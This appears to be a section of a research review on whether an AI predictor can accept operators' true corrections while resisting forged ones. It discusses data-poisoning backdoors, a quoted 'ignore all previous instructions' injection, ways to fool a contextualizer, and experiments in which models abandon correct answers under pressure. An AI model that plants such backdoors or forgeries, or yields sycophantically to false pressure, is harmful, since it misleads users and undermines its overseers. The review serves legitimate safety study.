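These results help in assessing LawZero's argument about a flooded internet. Fornasiere and colleagues claim that once the data are contextualized, each new page saying that the Earth is flat only improves the predictor's picture of the people who say so. Taken literally, this would require every such statement to have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. That can't be true of statements in general, because a predictor that learned nothing about the world from what people say would learn very little chemistry or history.

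The conclusion still holds for the flat Earth. If measurements have already driven the odds to a trillion to one against a flat Earth, and the predictor assigns only a 0.1% chance to the flood having a single origin, then the flood can multiply the odds in favor of a flat Earth by at most 1,000. The odds would still be a billion to one against.

A more obscure claim gets less protection. Suppose an attacker floods the internet with the statement that a small company's water filter leaches lead, and the predictor starts at 20 to 1 against. If it assigns the same 0.1% chance to a single origin, the flood could raise the probability to as much as 98%. If it assigns a 50% chance, the flood could raise the probability to at most 9%. The protection therefore comes from recognizing copies or from having plenty of other evidence.

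An attacker might also target the predictor's beliefs about the speakers. The flood is supposed to teach the predictor about the people who made the statements, but a communication act is a true record only if the named person really said it. Forged statements would teach the predictor falsehoods about those people. For example, someone who published absurd claims under an operator's name could lower the predictor's trust in that operator without persuading it of anything else.

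Contextualization gives better protection against commands than against assertions. Attackers can hijack some language models by hiding an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document. LawZero argues that its predictor would treat this as the fact that somebody wrote those words, and it isn't trained to follow instructions in text. This protects the predictor from hidden commands, but a hidden lie can still mislead it because it uses the lie as evidence, just as it uses honest testimony.

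Bengio and colleagues concede that contextualization doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution, or attacks on the contextualizer, the program that sorts text into facts and assertions. Fooling the contextualizer could be far more effective than flooding the web with false claims, because if it mistook a single false sentence for an instrument reading, the predictor would treat that sentence as certain.

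Their formal argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to make the resulting predictor cause a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they place attacks of this kind outside the paper's scope, along with adversarial queries. An attack by selection need not involve any false records. For example, a water company could publish every clean reading from its wells and withhold the others. A predictor could discount the published readings, but it would first need some evidence of what the company had left out.

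### Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers have tested poisoning on ordinary language models, which learn from raw text. The results show the weakness that contextualization should remove, but the researchers did not test whether it does.

Early work measured poisoning as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), found that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Larger models normally train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to poison more pages, and the threat seemed to shrink as models grew.

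In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

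The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

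These attacks planted backdoors rather than false beliefs. A rare trigger followed by gibberish contradicts almost nothing in the training data, whereas a false claim about the world usually contradicts true statements about the same thing. So 250 documents may be far too few to teach a model that the Earth is flat. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

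Backdoors could still be a problem for a predictor. If a trigger made it underestimate harm, the guardrail would release answers it should withhold, and tests on ordinary questions would not detect the problem. This is another reason to define robustness by how the predictor responds to the worst message someone could send.

The results also raise a doubt about the Bayesian argument. An exact posterior gives little weight to 250 documents with an obvious common origin, but a neural network learns through repeated small adjustments. In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the outcome. A network trained to approximate the posterior would have to learn to discount copies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to inserted gibberish changes with model size and over the course of training, so the number of poisoned examples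 needed is not constant.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public discussion interfaces, where anyone can add text to somebody else's web page. It presents a method for estimating how much of this text survives web crawling and developers' filtering, and concludes that such attacks are feasible. Such comments would be hard for a contextualizer to handle, because the page's publisher didn't write them.

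*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts. The measured belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came within the first 100 documents.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked whether a model that repeats a false fact also acts on it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matched copies on the true versions. The models trained on the false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of cases.

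Then they used the models in a guessing game. A fixed program asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four given cities. It then picks the city that best fits the answers from a board of eight, which the model never sees. False training raised the share of games in which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the matched copies. On this measure, the damage was much smaller than the direct question suggested.

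A test that checks only which answer the model prefers could also understate the effect of false testimony. Total accuracy in the game fell by up to 26 points, because half-changed answers often led the program to a third city. In a run with 500 statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some of the altered facts. Those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The model's preference for the true capital on these facts had shrunk almost to zero but had not reversed. Recording the probability, as $R$ does, could detect this change.

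Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales, but 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the false posts, models reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some of the models stopped giving the inflated number but still reported arrests, so checking the number alone would have suggested that they had recovered.

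Later training on the truth restored the models' direct answers about the altered facts, but not the decisions that depended on those facts.

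## The argument that the two properties conflict

A predictor can be perfectly correctable by repeating its operators, or perfectly robust by ignoring all testimony, but a useful one has to do well on both measures at once. The argument that no design can do so has three premises:

1. A correctable predictor moves on a true correction even when its own evidence points the other way.
2. A deceiver can send messages that look like true corrections.
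3. The predictor has only the message and its own evidence to go on.

Therefore a correctable predictor also moves on false corrections.

For example, in the village whose kit always reads clean because it can't detect the contaminant, an operator correctly writes to the predictor that a laboratory found arsenic in the water. In a second village, the kit works and the well is clean, but someone who sells bottled water sends the predictor the same message. The predictor has the same readings and message in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and if the operator's message changes that answer, the seller's will too.

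This version of the argument works only if the two cases match exactly. Most forgeries are imperfect, and a predictor can exploit the differences, but only up to a limit.

### A limit on telling genuine corrections from forged ones

Call a correction genuine if an operator sends it and it is true, and forged if it is a false assertion made to look like one. Let $G(m)$ be the probability that a genuine correction consists of the message $m$, and $F(m)$ the probability that a forged one does. The total variation distance between the two kinds of message is

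$$d = \max_{S}\,\big[G(S) - F(S)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |G(m) - F(m)| = 1 - \sum_m \min\{G(m), F(m)\}$$

where $S$ can be any set of messages. The distance is 0 if forgeries are perfect copies, and 1 if no message could belong to both kinds. The last sum is the overlap between them.

Now take any rule for deciding which corrections to accept, where accepting one means moving the output far enough to count as corrected. Let $a(m)$ be the probability that the rule accepts the message $m$. It accepts a share $A_G = \sum_m a(m)G(m)$ of genuine corrections and a share $A_F = \sum_m a(m)F(m)$ of forged ones. Then

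$$A_G - A_F = \sum_m a(m)\big[G(m) - F(m)\big] \le \sum_{m:\,G(m) > F(m)} \big[G(m) - F(m)\big] = d$$

The inequality holds because neither of two changes can lower the sum. The first leaves out the messages that are more common among forgeries, whose terms are all negative or zero. The second replaces $a(m)$ with 1 in the remaining terms, and $a(m)$ is never more than 1. The sum then equals the gap for the set of messages that are more common among genuine corrections, and no other set has a larger gap.

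The proof assumes nothing about how the rule works, so the limit applies equally to a neural network and to an exact Bayesian calculation. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same bound to programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the overlap is a property of the evidence, so a better classifier can't remove it.

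If the distance is 0.3 and the predictor accepts 95% of genuine corrections, it will accept at least 65% of forged ones. For it to accept 95% of genuine corrections and no more than 1% of forged ones, the distance would have to be at least 0.94.

The 65% is a best case. Suppose 95% of genuine corrections name a laboratory, 65% of forged ones do, and the messages are otherwise indistinguishable. A rule that accepts only messages naming a laboratory then accepts 95% of genuine corrections and 65% of forgeries. If the shares are 50% and 20% instead, the distance is still 0.3. But to accept 95% of genuine corrections, the predictor must also accept 90% of the messages that name no laboratory, which means accepting 92% of forgeries.

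Forgers can also reduce the distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) makes this point about text detectors, which an adversary can evade by imitating human writing more closely. A forger who has seen a few genuine corrections can start naming laboratories. Once 95% of forged corrections name one, the distance in this example is zero and the predictor accepts forged corrections as often as genuine ones.

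The bound separates how readily a predictor accepts corrections from how well it tells true corrections from false ones. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory to measure the two separately in language models. Making a predictor readier to accept corrections improves correctability but reduces robustness. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports this trade-off in models answering medical questions. To improve both, a predictor must get better at telling true corrections from false ones, and once it makes full use of the evidence it has, only a larger distance makes that possible.

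### When genuine corrections are rare

How many answers end up right or wrong depends on both the acceptance rates and how often the predictor needed correcting. Suppose a predictor gives each of a million claims a probability of 99.9%, and it is wrong about 1 in 1,000 of them. Operators contest 90% of its errors. People who are lying or mistaken contest 1 in 100 of the claims it has right.

The predictor is wrong about 1,000 claims, and operators contradict it on 900 of them. It is right about 999,000, and false assertions contradict it on 9,990 of them. Only 900 of the 10,890 contradictions, about 8%, are genuine corrections. The table shows the results under three policies, the last of which uses the acceptance rates from the laboratory example.

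| Policy | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always yield | 900 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| Accept 95% of genuine and 65% of false corrections | 855 | 6,494 | 6,639 |

A predictor that always yields to correction ends up with ten times as many errors as one that ignores everyone. The filter helps, but yielding still does far more harm than good.

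A better-chosen filter with the same distance of 0.3 could fix more errors than it introduces, but only by rejecting most genuine corrections. It would need $900A_G > 9{,}990A_F$, so it must accept false corrections less than about 9% as often as genuine ones. Since the two acceptance rates can differ by at most 0.3, the filter can't accept more than about 33% of genuine corrections.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a general formula for when yielding stops helping. If challenges lead a model to correct a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandon a share $k$ of its right ones, they improve its accuracy only if its initial accuracy was below $c/(c+k)$. Here $c$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 0.01, so the break-even accuracy is 98.9%. Always yielding to corrections of this quality would therefore make a predictor that is right 95% of the time more accurate, but one that is right 99.9% of the time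 less accurate.

The result also depends on how common false assertions are. If only 1 in 10,000 correct claims were contested, 90% of contradictions would be genuine corrections, and always yielding would be a good policy. But an attacker who can easily send messages can make false assertions as common as they like.

A predictor can give any probability between yielding to an operator and ignoring them. Under Bayes's rule, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999 by a likelihood ratio of 90 again gives a probability of about 8%. An operator who contests a confident error therefore raises the probability that the predictor gives to the truth from 0.1% to about 8%. That is well short of the 50% that would count as a correction, but it might be enough for someone to send a water sample to a laboratory.

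### Corrections that carry their own proof

The premise that a deceiver can imitate a true correction fails when the correction comes with evidence that anyone can check. Suppose a predictor is confident that 8,051 is prime, and an operator replies that it equals 83 × 97. A few lines of code can confirm the multiplication. Nobody can send a message like this about a number that is prime, so the total variation distance is 1, and the predictor can accept every genuine correction of this kind without accepting any forgeries. The sender's identity doesn't matter either. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) points out that a logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source. The Scientist AI can take in such corrections as factual records.

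An operator can sometimes do nearly as well by pointing to evidence the predictor already has. If the test kit's manual is in the training data, the operator can write that arsenic isn't on the manual's list of detectable substances. If a forger wrote the same about a kit that does detect arsenic, the claim would be false, and the predictor could check it against the manual. An exact posterior would already account for the manual, so this kind of correction helps only when the neural network has failed to use evidence it was given.

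The predictor can't settle most corrections this way. An operator can attach a laboratory report, but a forger can attach an invented one, and the predictor can't sample the well to tell them apart. Checking would then catch only careless forgeries, such as reports with impossible numbers.

Current language models often miss even those. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Some models mentioned that the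 numbers looked suspicious but relied on them anyway. Instructions to check the statistics mostly made models more skeptical of valid and invalid numbers alike, even when the instructions listed the exact tests to run.

Citations can also mislead a model that can't look them up. Basta and colleagues tested how seven models responded to challenges from simulated users, who cited real publications when they were right and invented ones when they were wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, the citations made five of the models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. A deceiver can therefore benefit from citing publications that don't exist.

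These failures are specific to particular models, and better training might fix them. The limit on what a predictor can check is harder to remove. A predictor will often have to rely on what someone tells it about a well, a witness's motives or an unpublished experiment.

### Errors the predictor can anticipate

A predictor might learn from its record where it tends to go wrong. It could then give its own evidence less weight on those topics and be easy to correct there, while staying firm on others. The premise that a correction has to move the predictor against its own evidence would then no longer hold, because that evidence would include the fact that it often errs on similar claims.

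The gain could be large. Suppose 10,000 of the million claims depend on one brand of test kit, and 900 of the predictor's 1,000 errors are among them. At the same rates as before, operators contest 810 of those errors, and there are false assertions against 91 of the 9,100 correct claims in the group. If the predictor yields only on claims that depend on this kit, it fixes 810 errors and introduces 91, which leaves 281 errors in total.

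But a calibrated predictor that knew this about the kit would have given those claims about 91%, not 99.9%, because it is wrong about 9% of them. It would then accept a correction by an ordinary application of Bayes's rule. Knowing where it errs makes the predictor less confident in those errors, and the difficulty was in correcting confident ones. The conflict is worse for the remaining 100 errors, which are spread over 990,000 claims that the predictor has no special reason to doubt. Operators contest 90 of these errors, while false assertions contradict 9,899 of the correct claims, so fewer than 1 in 100 contradictions are genuine.

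The evidence from language models on how many errors it misses is mixed. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its confidence was still useful for ranking which were most promising. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six AI laboratories, found that models often reported confidence of 90% or more but were right much less often. The share of errors made with high confidence depended on the scoring method, but there were a substantial number under every method.

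Partial self-knowledge may also be too weak to guide corrections. To help models keep their right answers when challenged, Lee altered their internal activity, but only when a separate classifier judged that the answer was probably right. The classifier scored a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the intervention improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the true answers to decide where to intervene. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points. These models are small and the method of altering them was crude, so a larger predictor trained to be calibrated might do better.

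### Origin, cost and history

A real system could use much more than the message and its own evidence, which are all the predictor has under the argument's premise. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a message, the sender may have a long record, and an acceptance rule can require something that is harder for a deceiver to provide than for an honest operator. Adding such information can never reduce the total variation distance, because a rule need not use it, and it can increase the distance a great deal.

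A sender's history can make genuine and forged corrections easier to tell apart. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the distance between two kinds of source approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples from the same source accumulate. In the laboratory example, where 95% of genuine corrections and 65% of forged ones name a laboratory, the distance is 0.3 for a single message, 0.83 for ten messages from the same sender, and 0.94 for twenty. A rule that trusts senders who named a laboratory in at least 17 of their 20 messages would accept 98% of genuine senders and 4% of forgers. If each contradiction in the million-claim example came from a sender with a 20-message record, this rule would reduce the predictor's errors from 1,000 to about 560.

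This calculation assumes that every sender is either always genuine or always a forger, and that forgers don't adapt. A longer record doesn't help against a strategic sender, whose history looks honest until the crucial lie.

The system could also ask questions. Schnell compares a program that inspects a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the previous answer. The interrogator can help create the evidence by looking for questions that a human and a machine would answer differently. The software around a predictor could ask which laboratory tested the water, who took the sample and what the detection limit was. A forger has to invent answers that fit together and agree with other records, while a genuine operator can look them up. Questions should therefore work best against people who know much less than the operator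 they are imitating.

None of this helps much when a real operator is sincerely wrong. The message comes from the right person, who has a record of honesty, put the usual effort into sending it, and will answer every question in good faith. Better information about the sender can keep outsiders from posing as operators, but an operator's false corrections may still be almost indistinguishable from the same operator's true ones.

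### Openness and vigilance in people

People also have to learn from others without believing everything they hear. Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed. Listeners use some of these mechanisms to judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others to judge what the speaker says, mainly by checking whether it fits with what they already believe.

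Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance must have evolved together with human communication, because listening would stop being worthwhile if speakers could deceive at will. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to how people walk comfortably among strangers on a crowded street, partly because everyone watches where the others are going.

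They don't claim that vigilance filters out falsehoods perfectly. They distinguish three cases in which a listener hears something that contradicts an existing belief. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can reject the message. If the source is authoritative and the belief is weak, the listener can change the belief. But if the listener is confident in both the source and the belief, the listener must revise one of them, and it isn't obvious which. The same difficulty arises when a trusted operator contradicts a confident predictor.

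The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, is more optimistic. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he describes people as having "open vigilance", which guards against harmful beliefs but still lets them change their minds when they get good evidence. In "People Are Less Gullible Than You Think", an article in *Reason* magazine, he rejects the idea that deceivers and listeners are locked in an arms race and compares communication to diet instead. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves and need few defenses against other foods. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they take more care to learn what makes them ill. Mercier argues that humans similarly respond to a far wider range of messages than other primates do, and are more vigilant about them.

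Mercier claims that listeners became more open by getting better at telling true messages from false ones, which amounts to using more of the available evidence. This is compatible with the total variation bound, because the argument for a conflict holds the distance between true and false messages fixed, so that any gain in openness reduces protection. If Mercier is right, the human case shows that a learner can improve on both measures over time, though the two may still conflict at any given level of ability.

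Mercier's account also suggests that when the evidence is ambiguous, people tend to be hard to deceive but also hard to correct. By default, they reject messages that conflict with what they already believe, including many that are true. Overcoming this takes long-established trust, demonstrated expertise or a sound argument, and Mercier notes that accurate but counterintuitive scientific findings struggle to gain acceptance as a result.

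## What experiments on language models show

There is no contextualized predictor to test yet, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models. Most are assistants trained on human approval, which tends to reward agreeing with the user. Many tests measure only "sycophancy", which means giving way to a user at the expense of accuracy. The more useful tests measure how often the same model accepts true corrections and how often it accepts false ones. The total variation bound limits the gap between these two rates, and a wider gap means the model is better at telling true corrections from false ones.

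### Pressure without evidence

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* used a test called MED-STRESS, in which nine models answered 800 medical questions and a simulated user then pressed them for three turns to change their answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered these questions correctly beforehand, so lack of knowledge explains few of the failures.

The pressure took four forms. In the mildest, the user only asked the model to verify its answer and reflect. In the harshest, the user posed as a senior doctor and then as the chief of medicine, who demanded a particular wrong diagnosis and threatened to report the model for incompetence. In the other two, the user either claimed that the patient's symptoms were contradictory or warned that the patient might die.

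GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its initially correct diagnoses when the user only asked it to verify them, 58% after the safety warnings, 63% after the alleged contradictions and 96% under pressure from the senior doctor. Its initial accuracy of 98% was the highest of the nine models, but it kept an average of 42% of its correct answers across the four kinds of pressure, compared with 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

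The contrast between 16% and 96% isn't purely an effect of rank, because the chief of medicine said that the diagnosis was wrong and named another one, while the mild user did neither. A good reasoner should also give some weight to a chief of medicine's opinion. But if GPT-4o's confidence had matched its 98% accuracy on these questions, its odds would have been about 46 to 1 in favor of its diagnosis. The chief's objection would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 46 just to make the odds even. A calibrated model would usually have kept its answer and become less confident in it.

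The researchers also tried a system prompt that told models to change a diagnosis only when the user presented new clinical facts. This raised the share of correct answers that GPT-4o kept from 42% to 93%, but Llama's share rose only from 2% to 8%. The researchers didn't use this prompt when they tested valid corrections, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would still accept such corrections with the prompt in place.

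### True and false corrections in the same form

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used a test called DuET-PD to measure how often models accept true corrections and how often they accept false ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. A simulated user then argued over three turns for the right answer if the model had answered wrongly, or for a plausible wrong answer if it had answered correctly. True and false corrections followed the same template. Each asserted that the correct answer was "actually" a different one, and most then added an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion.

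The table shows the share of corrections that had changed the model's answer by the end of the third turn.

| Model | Knowledge: true accepted | Knowledge: false accepted | Safety: true accepted | Safety: false accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Average of nine models | 93.2% | 79.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

On the knowledge questions, Llama seems easier to correct than GPT-4o because it accepted nearly every correction, true or false. Tan and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's lower acceptance of true corrections as stubbornness that comes with greater capability. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o was also much better at distinguishing true corrections from false ones. Its acceptance rates for the two differed by 34 percentage points, compared with 2 for Llama. On the safety questions, Llama accepted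 false corrections more often than true ones.

Adding an argument made GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini more likely to accept corrections, but barely changed this gap between true and false ones. Compared with a bare assertion, an appeal to evidence raised the acceptance of true corrections from 78% to 86% and of false ones from 32% to 41%. This is unsurprising, since another language model had written most of the "evidence" for both sides and the models being tested could not look it up.

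In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected questions that two models had answered differently, and challenged one model with the other's answer or reasoning. The challenged model was right in about half the cases. They varied how they presented the challenge. The table gives averages over eight models.

| How the challenge reached the model | True accepted | False accepted | Gap in points |
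|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 |
| The other model's full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 |
| The other model's answer alone, in neutral wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 |
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 |

Depending on how a correction was presented, models accepted between 16% and 76% of false corrections, but the gap between their acceptance rates for true and false corrections stayed between 15 and 25 percentage points. Presentation therefore affected how readily models yielded much more than how well they told true corrections from false ones. Models yielded most often to a blunt assertion, and the gap for blunt assertions was among the smallest.

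The side-by-side version produced a wider gap than the version with full reasoning, although both contained the same arguments. So the models had not been using all the available information when a user made the challenge. In principle, better training could help them use more of it, without any new evidence about who is right.

Newer models have similar weaknesses. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by a relative 34% when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. Strong models such as DeepSeek V3.2 were among the most vulnerable.

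*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, reports that more forceful disagreement made models easier to mislead and often easier to correct. But the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was among the best in mathematics at both resisting misleading objections and accepting corrections. This combination may be easier to achieve in mathematics because a model can check a correction by redoing the calculation.

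### Training a model to do both

Researchers can train models to resist false corrections, but if they do only that, the models tend to reject true ones as well. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to teach both skills with a method called persuasion-balanced training. It works in five steps:

1. Two small models answer the same trivia question independently, which makes disagreement more likely.
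2. They then discuss it for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies. Some prompts tell it to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others tell it to be accepting or resistant. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations.
3. Each reply earns one point if it gives the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A reply that is right and leads to two more right answers scores 3, even if it had to contradict the other model to get there.
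4. The researchers pair alternative replies from the same point in a conversation and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. They keep only pairs whose answers differ, and discard some examples of resistance so that there are as many examples of accepting a correction.
5. They train a model first to imitate the preferred replies, and then to make them more probable than the rejected ones. The second stage uses a standard method called direct preference optimization.

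They tested the results on new trivia conversations, half with a false correction of a right answer and half with a true correction of a wrong one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Training | Right answer after a false correction | Right answer after a true correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

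Models trained only for resistance accepted almost no true corrections. Their resistance didn't improve on this test either, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. Balanced training improved both measures, except that the smallest model, Mistral-7B, became somewhat harder to correct. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, balanced training raised resistance from 27% to 62% and left the acceptance of true corrections almost unchanged, at about 60%.

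The researchers then examined what determined when the trained 8B model switched answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time, and only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one had a significant effect. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one.

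This rule fixes errors when the model already gave the right answer a reasonable probability and someone only had to mention it. It does little when the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, because the wrong answer will still seem more likely. The measure $C(\varepsilon,\tau)$ is about these confident errors, so the large gains on trivia questions are weak evidence about whether an operator could correct one.

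Building on this work, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations, rewritten so that it rebutted false corrections and accepted true ones. On safety questions, the model then accepted 14% of false corrections, down from 94%, while its acceptance of true ones barely changed, from 72% to 70%. On knowledge questions, its acceptance of false corrections fell from 97% to 74%, and of true ones from 99% to 89%. When the model was trained only to resist corrections, it accepted just 1% of true ones on safety questions.

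False corrections are probably easier to detect on safety questions because they argue for the unsafe option. The comparison is also slightly uneven because training raised the model's initial safety accuracy from 72% to 89%, which left fewer and possibly different errors for the true corrections in the second test to address.

### The trade-off in MED-STRESS

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* compares both of these methods with a third, resilience-oriented fine-tuning, which trains models on conversations in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 defends correct diagnoses against pressure. The researchers then gave the trained models valid clinical evidence where the models had answered wrongly, and pressure without evidence where they had answered correctly.

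The table's third column comes from the main MED-STRESS test on Llama-3.1-8B, and its last column is the simple average of the second and third.

| Training | Valid corrections accepted | Right answers kept under pressure | Overall score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' balanced training | 98% | 11% | 36% | 55% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 78% | 61% | 68% | 70% |
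| Resilience-oriented fine-tuning | 60% | 99.8% | 90% | 80% |

The overall score favors firmness because it counts every question equally, and the trained models were right at first on about 75% of them. For resilience-oriented fine-tuning, a model that starts with 77% of its answers right, keeps 99.8% of those and corrects 60% of the rest ends up right about 91% of the time, close to the published 90%. The same calculation comes within 3 points of the published scores for the other two methods.

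With equal weights, the order stays the same, but the firmest model's lead over persuasion-balanced training shrinks from 22 points to 10. The firmest model would stay ahead as long as its first answer was right on at least a third of the questions. If its first answer was right on less than about 28%, the most yielding model would come first.

The right weighting depends on the purpose. In the earlier example with a million claims, 92% of the contradictions were false, which would justify an even heavier weight on firmness. But an operator who has found an error and can prove it mainly needs to know how often the model accepts valid corrections, and the firmest model rejected 40% of them.

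Robustness and correctability didn't have to conflict in these experiments. Only the valid corrections came with new clinical evidence, so an ideal reasoner could have accepted all of them and resisted nearly all of the false pressure. In terms of the total variation bound, the two kinds of message were almost completely distinguishable. The trade-off came from the training methods, which made the models firmer or more yielding without fully teaching them to look for evidence.

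The comparison also favored resilience-oriented fine-tuning, because its training conversations contained the same four kinds of pressure as the test. Tan and colleagues' training had worked well on their own safety questions, but their model kept only 11% of its right answers on this test. This may be because their true and false corrections had the same form, so a model trained on them could not learn to give more weight to corrections with evidence.

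Training can teach models to check at least some kinds of claim. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave models math problems along with false equations from a simulated user. On problems that GPT-4o-mini could normally solve, the equations cut its accuracy from 98% to 86%, and telling it to correct any errors raised its accuracy only to 88%. Training it on about 1,000 solutions that began by correcting the error raised its accuracy to 96%, almost the same as without the false equations. Feng and colleagues didn't test how the model responds to true corrections, but a model that checks equations has no need to reject valid ones.

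### Room to reason

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers run the tests. Lee challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%. On a set of school science questions, it corrected 21% of its wrong answers with the shorter limit and 50% with the longer one, and abandoned 3.6% of its right answers under both limits.

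When replies were short, a single tendency to change the answer seemed to make the model both abandon right answers and correct errors. Lee altered the model's internal activity to suppress that tendency while it answered without reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6% to zero, but the share of errors it corrected also fell, from 14% to 1.5%. With longer replies, the link between the two behaviors largely disappeared. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly reports that written reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones.

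The user in Lee's experiment gave the model no information, so the model could correct only errors it could find by itself. Reasoning for longer could help a neural network that had miscalculated the posterior, but not a predictor that had learned from a blind test kit, because it would reach the same conclusion from the same readings.

### Long conversations and changed answers

Reasoning doesn't protect models from a persistent user. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had one language model play a person who firmly believed something false and offered a new argument at every turn. They counted a target model as having collapsed once it stated the falsehood as true without qualification. On 100 questions with false assumptions, these were the collapse rates:

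| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The rates include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never gave the correct position in the first place. Since the user was always wrong, the test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra did better because it was more selective or just more stubborn.

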